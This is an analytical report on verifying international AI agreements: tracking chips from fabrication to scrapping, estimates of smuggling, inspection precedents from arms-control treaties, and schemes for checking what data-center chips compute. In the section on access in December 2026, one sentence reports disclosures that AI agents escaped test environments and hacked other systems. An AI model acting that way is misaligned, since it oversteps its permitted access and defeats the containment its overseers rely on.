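Requiring two parties with different interests to report the same transaction also helps. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Neither country's record would have raised suspicion by itself. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the largest alleged smuggling cases. The discrepancy is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because customs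 offices sometimes disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than looking for secret data centers. Secret data centers may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, but the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

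A chip's record could begin where TSMC prints the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, using lithography machines from ASML. Inspectors could count the wafers and the working dies cut from each. Most leading AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked to feed data to the logic fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC also mounts the dies and memory together in one package, using a process called CoWoS. Koopmanschap and Barten know of no alternative to CoWoS at a comparable scale or yield.

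Because several companies supply the parts, inspectors can compare their records. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* converts numbers of chips into the memory, packaging and wafers they use, and an inspectorate could reverse the calculation. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips contains eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Suppose the memory makers report selling 8.8 million stacks for Blackwells and Nvidia reports making a million of the chips. That leaves 800,000 stacks unaccounted for, enough for another 100,000 chips. Some of the stacks will have gone into packages that failed, so the inspectors would ask to see the scrap. To hide the extra chips, Nvidia would need the memory makers to falsify their records too.

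The manufacturer tests each chip after packaging, which is a good time to give it a serial number and enter it in a registry. The entry has to include the model, because the number of chips is a poor measure of compute. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent in compute to 23 million H100s, and Huawei to produce 1.5 million, equivalent to only 880,000.

The record becomes harder to keep once the chip is sold. Chip makers often deliver to companies that assemble servers, which sell the servers to cloud providers or brokers. A chip maker's revenue shows who bought the chip first but not where it ended up. A registry could require the seller and buyer to report every transfer, including resales, and whoever installs the chip to report its building and rack. Inspectors could then check the rack against the registry entry.

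An operator could report 10,000 chips as scrapped and move them to a covert project. Inspectors would have no reason to look for chips that the registry lists as scrapped, so they would need to watch the destruction or collect the remains.

Koopmanschap and Barten would add a presumption against any transfer of chips outside the regime, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. They expect this to work today because the parties could, if necessary, stop all production of new chips by closing a handful of plants. But they assess only whether this is technically possible. A threat to close TSMC's plants would be hard to believe, since most of the world's advanced electronics depend on them.

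### China's own supply chain

TSMC's hold on the market is becoming less useful to inspectors. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from the two South Korean companies, and Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled many of these parts. The Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, so the 1.5 million it expects for 2026 would nearly double production.

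In computing power, this is still less than 4% of what Nvidia sells. Huawei's main constraint is the shortage of HBM, and if it could use only Chinese-made HBM, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even so, inspectors should be concerned, because the 880,000 H100-equivalents of 2026 would fill 88 sites with 10,000 each. They would need the same access to SMIC and to the Chinese memory makers CXMT and XMC as they have to TSMC.

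Counting HBM would not be reliable either. About 750,000 of Huawei's chips for 2026 are a type that probably uses slower, more common memory. Huawei designed this type for the stage of inference in which a model reads the prompt, and it is less suited to work that needs data faster. But it has the same logic die as the version with HBM. Each chip is equivalent to about half an H100, so an HBM count would miss about 375,000 H100-equivalents.

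A secret chip factory is a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think plants able to make frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build covertly.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Between inspections, a chip could help to prove where it is. Servers at known locations send it a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. The servers then measure how long the reply takes. Since no signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

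greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 km away. It could be in Malaysia but not in China, whose nearest province, Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. An operator cannot speed up a reply to make a chip seem closer, but can delay one to make it seem farther away. Chips usually seem farther away than they are even without deliberate delay, because signals in optical fibre travel at only about two thirds of the speed of light and lose more time in network equipment. A slow reply therefore doesn't show that a chip is far away.

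Location verification suits export controls, which depend on which country a chip is in. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reports that the White House's AI Action Plan mentions "location verification features" as a way to enforce these controls.

Smugglers could defeat the location check by extracting a chip's cryptographic key and putting it in an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would send quick replies while the chip works in China. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper Scher and Thiergart wrote there warns that manufacturers did not design current chips' security to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. Chips already in use also lack the location-check feature, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install a firmware update to add it. An offline chip sends no reply, so an agreement would have to treat a missing reply as a reason for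 an inspection.

Signal delay is less useful for an agreement between the United States and China, because each would probably hide chips on its own territory. Inspectors would need to know whether a chip had moved from its declared site to another building 30 km away. That move would change the signal's round-trip time by about 0.2 milliseconds, which ordinary network variation can easily hide. A trusted server inside the declared building would be more precise, since a reply within 0.1 milliseconds puts the chip within 15 km. But someone would have to install that server and protect it from tampering, which requires the physical access that the method was meant to replace.

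### Balancing the books

A registry shows how many chips a party should have, and inspectors can count how many it does have. The difference is

unexplained chips = opening stock + new chips − retired chips − chips counted

with exports and imports added where the balance covers only one country. Nuclear inspectors call the equivalent figure "material unaccounted for". Suppose the parties start a year with 12 million H100-equivalents, add 8.6 million and retire 600,000. They should then have 20 million. If the count comes to 19.8 million, the error is only 1%, but it leaves 200,000 H100-equivalents unexplained. Together these could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks and one of 10^27 in five months.

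The 200,000 may not exist. Suppose the typical error is 1% for the opening stock and the count, 0.5% for new chips and 10% for retirements. In thousands, that is 120, 200, 43 and 60. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the whole balance is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(120² + 200² + 43² + 60²) ≈ 245

A gap of 200,000 chips is therefore no evidence of cheating. To have a 95% chance of detecting that 10,000 chips were missing, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, inspectors would need to reduce the typical error to about 3,000 chips, or 0.015% of the stock.

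Chips are separate objects, so errors in counting them come from bad records rather than the limits of measurement. Inspectors cannot measure the contents of a plutonium plant as precisely, because some of the metal always sticks to the pipes. If 50,000 chips are missing and clerks have entered 50,000 others twice, the totals will match, but comparing serial numbers will reveal both problems and show who last signed for each missing chip.

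Public data fall far short of this standard. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of this with more work, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Ownership data also don't show where the chips are, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centers covers only 15% of the total.

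Concentrated ownership makes the work easier. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An inspectorate that reconciled the books of these five companies would have covered most of the stock. Even so, such tallies can be wrong. In April 2026, Epoch AI discovered that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, which had inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, five times the gap in the example.

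Chips that have been sold but not yet installed are another difficulty. Assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but were running only 16 million. The other four million would have been in warehouses, on trucks or in unfinished buildings, where a thief or a cheating government could most easily divert them. A registry would need to list these chips separately and set a deadline for installing them.

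This account would grow quickly. The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, about ten million H100-equivalents would be in transit by the end of 2026 and nearly 50 million would exist worldwide. A 1% error in the worldwide total would leave almost half a million unaccounted for.

Scher and colleagues argue that old chips still matter despite this growth, because the danger of a hidden project depends on how many chips it has, not on their share of the world's stock. Rodriguez and Cox are less concerned in their summary of Plan A. They report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that parties could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. But 1% of the stock at the end of 2025 is 200,000 H100-equivalents. Whether that is tolerable depends on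 the purpose of the agreement. If the aim is to stop a cheater from overtaking everyone else, 200,000 may be too few to matter, but if the agreement forbids training above 10^24 FLOP, that many chips could exceed the limit in under four hours.

The same percentage error would also hide more compute in the United States than in China. Customs records suggest that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If the world stock were 20 million H100-equivalents, a 1% error would hide 144,000 of them in the United States and 20,000 in China. China therefore has more reason to insist on accurate counts, although complaints about missing chips usually come from American officials.

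### How many chips have already gone missing

The best evidence on chip diversion comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

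Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many chips had been diverted from legitimate supply chains to China. The first estimate, based on indictments and press investigations, was about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each might handle, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates support each other less than they seem to, because several cases appear in both and both rely heavily on journalists' reporting.

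The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. The known allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If they are all true, the total would be about 350,000 if they make up 80% of smuggling, and 2.8 million if they make up 10%. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Older evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The sellers' figures implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

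One of the cases is a small material balance. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The count does not explain the gap, and nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

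In the largest case, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China through brokers. According to the indictment, the front company lacked the capacity to store or use so many servers. A registry in which buyers had to report the building and rack where each chip was installed might have exposed the diversion within a few months, provided somebody checked the reports.

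Occasional checks by the seller were not enough to prevent smuggling. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to require Nvidia staff to visit and check that the customer had installed the equipment properly, but Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

If China joined an agreement, fewer chips might disappear through traders. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese authorities have had little reason to stop it, but under an agreement they would have to register the chips themselves. Their opening declaration would have to include hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies had obtained in breach of American law, and investigators would be able to trace the suppliers from the serial numbers. Chinese companies would therefore have a strong reason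 to leave those chips out unless the United States promised not to prosecute.

The smuggling figures are also a poor guide to what a determined government could hide. The known smugglers were traders and companies looking for a profit, and they had to get past customs officers and sellers who might report them. A government could order its customs service to falsify records, or tell a domestic manufacturer to underreport its production.

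## Inspectors at declared data centers

If a registry lists 10,000 chips in a building, somebody has to go there and check. Older treaties offer models. IAEA inspectors make routine visits to declared nuclear sites. American inspectors once lived beside a Soviet missile factory and watched it day and night. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that suspects another of cheating can request a short-notice "challenge inspection."

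*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) grades methods of checking AI hardware by how ready they are, and rates on-site inspection as deployable now. However, inspection takes a lot of labour, and inspectors see nothing between visits.

### A routine visit, step by step

Take a declared site with 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers, eight to a server.

The inspectorate would usually announce a routine visit some days ahead, because inspectors need visas, escorts and access to the racks. Hosts can then delay it. On 19 January 2017, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, told Syria that it would inspect the Barzah research centre ten days later. Syria postponed the visit on security grounds, and the inspectors did not get in until 25 February (Greengarden 2020, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under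 the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Even then, they did not see every area. A data-center operator could remove thousands of chips in five weeks, and could stop a forbidden workload within seconds.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives diplomatic privileges to inspectors' papers, samples and approved equipment. No AI company would want those privileges to apply at its data centers, because a pocket-sized drive can hold a model's weights. Hosts would probably insist that anything used to record data stay in the building.

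IAEA inspectors compare a nuclear plant with the design its owner has declared. Baker and colleagues propose doing the same at data centers, to make sure they contain no hidden rooms of undeclared chips. Inspectors could also trace the power and cooling. If an operator declares 10,000 H100s, which need about 10 megawatts, inspectors would have reason to ask about a 20-megawatt supply, though the operator may be planning to expand. Scher and Thiergart note that a mixture of old and new chips makes such comparisons difficult, since old chips are less energy-efficient.

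*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests inspecting only the largest clusters, and only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring. This can still catch a large diversion. If the operator has secretly removed 1,000 chips, or 125 servers, inspectors who look for 30 servers picked at random from the registry have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, by the IAEA's sampling formula. If only 16 chips are gone, the most that the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, they fill two servers and inspectors have to look for 970, so they might as well count everything. At five minutes a server, one pair of inspectors can check the sample of 30 in two and a half hours, while a full count takes five pairs about 21 hours. Inspectors would also have to open some servers, since a label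 on the case doesn't prove that the right chips are inside.

**Seals and cameras** keep the count valid after the inspectors leave. A seal suits chips in storage, but technicians keep opening the racks of a working data center to replace failed parts, so cameras are more useful there. Baker and colleagues suggest cameras that reveal tampering and that inspectors would check on site, as the IAEA does. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would more likely install their own cameras than rely on the operator's, and would point them at the chips to see whether anyone adds, removes or modifies one. If the inspectorate cannot rule out forbidden work, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require the operator to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices would confirm that they stay off.

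**Records.** Inspectors then compare what they have seen with electricity bills, delivery notes, repair logs and workload records. British officials who ran trial inspections at government sites learned to follow audit trails and look for anomalies, according to a summary in Tucker's *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002). As an example of an anomaly, Baker and colleagues describe a major AI company that says it spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. Checking whether a log truthfully describes what the chips computed is a harder, technical problem. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that nobody can verify rules on data-center computations today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible.

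**Interviews.** Inspectors can interview staff, such as a technician who may remember which racks were removed at night. The OPCW has relied on such witnesses in Syria since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Between March 2025 and April 2026, its staff visited 20 locations, took 19 samples and interviewed experts from the old weapons programme (OPCW, 2026). They also collected some 6,000 documents, and the new authorities gave them boxes containing more than 50,000 other pages. Witnesses would have had much more to fear from talking while Assad was in power, and an engineer whose government is hiding a training run would have similar reason to be afraid.

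After a challenge inspection, chemical weapons inspectors have 72 hours to submit preliminary findings and 20 days to show the inspected state a draft of the final report. The state can ask them to keep unrelated secrets out of the final report. That report must also assess how much access the state gave, so obstruction goes on record even if the inspectors find nothing. For AI, the preliminary findings would matter most, because a forbidden run could end before the final report arrived.

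**Disputed findings.** Under START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia took disputes to a joint commission that decided by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that diplomacy and this commission settled them. In January 2023, the United States complained that Russia had failed to meet for a session of the successor commission, under the New START treaty, since October 2021. A commission that needs both sides' agreement cannot resolve a dispute if one side does not attend.

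The number of visits needed depends on the compute threshold. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. An AI inspectorate with that capacity could visit each of 1,000 data centers above 10 megawatts three times a year, which might be enough for a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^25 would call for monthly visits, or 12,000 a year. If the agreement covered 20,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, 3,000 visits a year would reach each of them about once in seven years. Inspections of the chemical industry already leave gaps of that length. By June 2014, after 17 years, the OPCW had inspected just over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, according to the American Chemical Society.

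### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. The factory at Votkinsk in the Ural Mountains had assembled SS-20s and went on building a permitted intercontinental missile. About thirty American inspectors therefore lived next to it for thirteen years to check that no SS-20s came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at a missile plant in Magna, Utah.

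According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, the Americans patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter and monitored every road vehicle and railcar that left. They worked in shifts around the clock, always in pairs, with Soviet escorts and linguists present for any measurement. They entered the results on agreed forms, and each government kept an original of the reports, so both sides had the same record of a measurement even if they disagreed about what it meant.

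Their most serious dispute was over CargoScan, a scanner that produced images of the missiles inside closed railcars. In March 1990, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant during the dispute. Lifflander (2015), writing in the *Moscow Times*, calls this a rare low point for the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides agreed within the month on technical changes that met Soviet concerns about how the scanner worked without reducing what the treaty allowed it to do, and imaging began. Because the inspectors lived on site, they could report the railcar's departure at once, while occasional visitors might never have learned of it.

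INF inspections ended in 2001, but Votkinsk also came under START I. Americans were apparently still counting missiles there in 2009, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009). New START then replaced permanent monitoring with periodic inspections and data exchanges. Wasil and colleagues suggest that cost and greater trust may explain the change.

Scher and Thiergart think parties could set up similar monitoring at data center gates in less than two years, and that existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both sides could watch the footage. This would show whether chips enter or leave. But the missiles banned at Votkinsk had to leave by railcar, whereas a finished AI model can leave a data center through a network cable. Guards at the gate could therefore track how many chips are inside without learning what the chips had been used to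 make. Inspectors could also monitor network traffic, but this would expose a considerable amount of confidential information.

Permanent presence is also expensive. At thirty inspectors a site, the hundred largest data centers would need 3,000, about thirty times as many as the OPCW employs. Scher and colleagues nevertheless want continuous verification at every declared cluster, with more automation and less physical access for foreigners at sensitive ones. They point out that American slaughterhouses cannot operate unless a federal inspector is on site. This shows that private companies can operate under constant inspection, but these inspectors work for the companies' own government.

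### Challenge inspections and managed access

Routine visits and gate monitoring can become predictable enough for a cheater to work around. Challenge inspections are meant to prevent this, since any party can demand one anywhere on another party's territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets a time limit for each stage.

| Stage | Declared chemical plant | Undeclared place |
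|---|---|---|
| Notice before the team lands | At least 12 hours | At least 12 hours |
| Arrival at the perimeter | Within 24 hours of landing | Within 36 hours of landing |
| Entry | Within 3 hours of reaching the perimeter | Within 108 hours of landing |
| Length of inspection | Up to 84 hours | Up to 84 hours |

With the minimum notice, inspectors can enter a declared plant 39 hours after the host learns where they are going. Entering an undeclared site may take 120 hours, because the host can negotiate over the perimeter for days. 10,000 H100s take about three days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a developer subject to that ceiling could start a forbidden run when the notice arrived and finish it before inspectors entered an undeclared site, but not a declared one.

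The host does not have to start recording departing vehicles until 12 hours after the team lands, so at least a day passes with no recording required. Two or three lorries could remove 1,000 chips in that time. Even after monitoring begins, the inspectors may not search departing people or private cars. These rules make sense for tanks of nerve agent but not for AI chips, which fit in a rucksack. A version for data centers would need cameras already running at the exits, which is possible at declared sites.

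Inspectors work under managed access, which lets the host protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The host may cover equipment, remove papers from offices, limit laboratory tests to whether a banned chemical is present, or restrict inspectors to a certain share of the rooms, which they choose at random. If the host withholds something, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that the hidden item is unrelated to any violation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. British officials concluded from their trials that a host can offer some form of access to even the most sensitive building.

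For data centers, negotiators would have to rewrite the list of permitted measures. The convention lets hosts shroud computers and log them off, which is reasonable in a chemical inspection but would hide what data center inspectors need to examine. The limited laboratory test is a better model. Inspectors could use a device that reveals only whether a workload was permitted, if engineers can build one that both sides trust.

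### Why nobody has asked for one

As of July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW trains for one every year.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it, so the voting rules are not the obstacle. Practical gaps, such as the 51 parties that have not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, would delay an inspection but not prevent a state from requesting one.

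Tucker explains that states weigh the politics of an accusation, the risk to their intelligence sources and the prospect of a challenge in return. A request must include the information behind the suspicion, which may reveal the agent or intercept that supplied it. In 2002 Tucker noted that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations and that Cuba had accused the United States of them at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser had requested an inspection.

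An inspection that finds nothing can also strengthen a guilty party's position. Inspectors visited Barzah again in November 2017 and reported nothing inconsistent with the convention. Five months later, after a chlorine attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at Barzah and two other sites. Greengarden argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. But if that inspection had found nothing, the three countries would have had more trouble justifying any later attack. Syria had also shown that it could delay a visit by weeks.

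Syria is strong evidence against the idea that nobody needed a challenge inspection because the threat of one deterred violations. Its armed forces used chemical weapons after it joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW (2026) has consistently reported that its original declaration was neither accurate nor complete. In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared munitions there, including rockets of the type that killed people in Ghouta in 2013, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). This was almost thirteen years after Syria joined, and the inspectors had the help of a new government that wanted them to succeed.

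### Who should inspect

Researchers at two-day online workshops run by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in April 2026 looked for patterns in the centre's database of arms control agreements. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used the same 99 mechanisms but counted 31 agreements.

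| | Two-party treaties (61 mechanisms) | Treaties with more parties (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| Parties inspect each other | 95% | 53% |
| An international body inspects | 5% | 47% |

International bodies run only 21% of all the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 that involve challenges. They also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, modelled on the OPCW. Chennery and colleagues would start with two-party agreements under which governments oversee laboratories, while preparing an international body for later.

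These figures show what negotiators wrote into treaties, not whether the provisions worked. The Chemical Weapons Convention assigns challenge inspections to an international body, but those provisions have never been used. The figures also don't settle the question for AI, because the most important agreement would be between the United States and China, even if a hundred other states joined. If the historical pattern held, those two would inspect each other.

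An advantage of mutual inspection is that each inspector has a strong motive to find violations. The inspecting government can also send its best engineers without waiting for an international agency to approve funding. Each side also hosts the other's inspectors, which discourages petty obstruction. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how the Americans were treating Soviet inspectors at Magna. But other countries may dismiss a rival's findings as propaganda, and inspections can end if relations between the two governments break down. Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States then revoked Russian inspectors' visas. By contrast, IAEA inspectors continued to work in Iran for years after the United States left the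 Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

An international body still depends on its members for money and people. Koblentz (October 2026) warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons just as the OPCW was making progress in Syria. An AI inspectorate that relied on American and Chinese contributions would be exposed to the same pressure from the two states it most needed to inspect.

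Recruitment would be harder than for older inspectorates. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Higher pay alone could solve much of this problem. Three hundred engineers at $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, about a tenth of the price of 100,000 H100s. Most of the work of counting servers and checking seals also requires good technicians, not leading researchers. But governments would have to be willing to pay inspectors far more than their other officials, and inspectors who hoped to join an AI company later might be lenient with it.

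Copying the chemical treaty's staffing rules would make matters worse. The OPCW generally limits inspectors to seven years and says this makes it hard to keep the right mix of skills. In November 2024 its members allowed it to rehire former inspectors, which it says has noticeably helped. Challenge teams also may not include nationals of the accusing or accused state. In a dispute between the United States and China, that rule would exclude everyone from the two countries with the most experience of building frontier AI. An AI agreement could instead give each side an equal number of its own experts on the team, under a leader from a third country.

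AI also changes faster than the technologies inspectors are used to. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, chemical inspectors still largely follow procedures from 1997, while AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. The IAEA got its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. AI negotiators could put the aims and rights of access in the treaty and let a technical committee update the procedures, so that a new kind of chip would not require another ratification. The parties would then have to decide what happens when the committee cannot agree, because a state that wanted weaker inspections could block every update.

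### Automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also conclude from the unused challenge inspections that states are reluctant to accuse a violator protected by a great power. They propose that unusual readings in monitoring data should trigger an inspection automatically. The data would come from power grids, chip exports, cloud services and voluntary reports from operators. No government would have to make an accusation, reveal a source or risk immediate retaliation.

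The number of visits would be manageable at large sites. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, monthly tests would cause about 120 unnecessary visits a year at 1,000 large data centers, but 2,400 at 20,000 smaller ones. A cheater who knows the trigger can stay just below it, for example by running a forbidden workload at a steady power level that resembles ordinary inference. If the trigger is secret, the inspected state will suspect that it was chosen for political reasons. Much of the data also comes from the inspected state, which could falsify its grid records.

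A state with a good informant may know about a violation that no sensor has detected, so an agreement would still need inspections on request. To make requests less provocative, negotiators could give each party a yearly quota of inspections that it could request without stating reasons. Because parties would be expected to use their quotas, a request would look routine. Under both automatic triggers and quotas, however, the host must still let inspectors in, even at a military data center in China or the United States.

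### The access that exists in December 2026

The European Commission has the broadest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and the Commission reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption puts such testing out of the Commission's reach (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

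If the lawyers are right, the Commission cannot examine models at the stage when a rival would most want to know about them. Even if they are wrong, its leverage comes from the European market, so a Chinese or American military laboratory that sells nothing in Europe has no reason to let the Commission's officials in.

Some outside assessors already work inside American AI companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November, bringing in METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope. These assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact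 confidential information and ask for delays, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

This resembles the permanent presence at Votkinsk in form, and the assessors see much more of the work than the Americans at the factory gate did. But the companies chose the assessors and set the terms, and no treaty obliges either company to keep them. Their job is to judge the safety of models and company practices, not to prove to Beijing that no chips are missing. Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on six people from a Californian non-profit, just as Washington would not accept the word of assessors invited by a Chinese company.

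According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three proposals in the US Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None was law on 4 December. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to inspection because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

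These evaluators would be American officials in American companies, so their findings would reassure the US government but not China's. The bills could still make a later agreement easier. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host country consider its constitutional rules on property and searches when deciding how much access to give, and most data centers in the United States are private. A government with its own legal right to enter them could more easily bring foreign inspectors along.

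## Checking what declared chips compute

A correct chip count does not show what the chips compute. The operator of a site with 10,000 declared H100s can switch them from answering customers' prompts to training a forbidden model by loading different software.

Even a site that honestly serves customers has spare computing capacity. How fast a chip generates text depends mostly on how fast it can fetch data from memory, so inference usually uses less than half of the chip's computing power. If an operator could use a fifth of the peak computing power of 10,000 H100s for hidden training, the training would reach 10^25 FLOP in 58 days without the operator falsifying any answers. Inspectors therefore need evidence both that the reported work is genuine and that the chips did nothing else.

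### One check from start to finish

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes how a check could work between two rival states that have the world's best hackers and don't trust chips made by each other. The check would also work with chips already in use. For example, Chinese inspectors might check how a data center in the United States processed a single customer prompt.

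The prompt arrives by optical fibre at a group of a few hundred chips. A splitter, made by fusing two strands of glass, sends a copy of the light to a network tap, a simple device with no software for an attacker to change. The tap cuts the traffic into blocks and computes a hash of each one. A hash is a short number that changes completely if a single character of the data changes, and nobody can recover the data from it. The hashes go to the Chinese inspectors, while the prompt and the answer stay in the building. The operator keeps the full traffic and a list of what each part contained.

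The operator can no longer change its account of what its chips computed. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random, using the sampling arithmetic already described, and send their choices over a one-way optical cable. The operator must produce the matching traffic. That traffic, the model and its settings go into a sealed facility inside the data center, where computers rerun the prompt to see whether they get the recorded answer and check that the model is on the approved list. The draft calls for at least three separate clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. If all the clusters get the same result, a short message leaves the facility, normally containing only the hashes that passed.

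| Step | What the operator has to trust | What the inspectors have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The tap hashes the traffic | The glass splitter, which lets it recompute every hash and catch a dishonest tap | Their own tap, and the guards and cameras that stop anyone running a cable around it |
| The hashes leave | That nobody can reverse a hash | That nobody can find other data with the same hash |
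| The inspectors pick a sample | The one-way cable | Their own random numbers |
| The facility re-executes it | The walls and monitoring that keep the inspectors' cluster from transmitting | Their own cluster |
| The verdict leaves | The splitters that show it exactly what the inspectors receive | The splitters that show them whether anyone altered the message on its way out |

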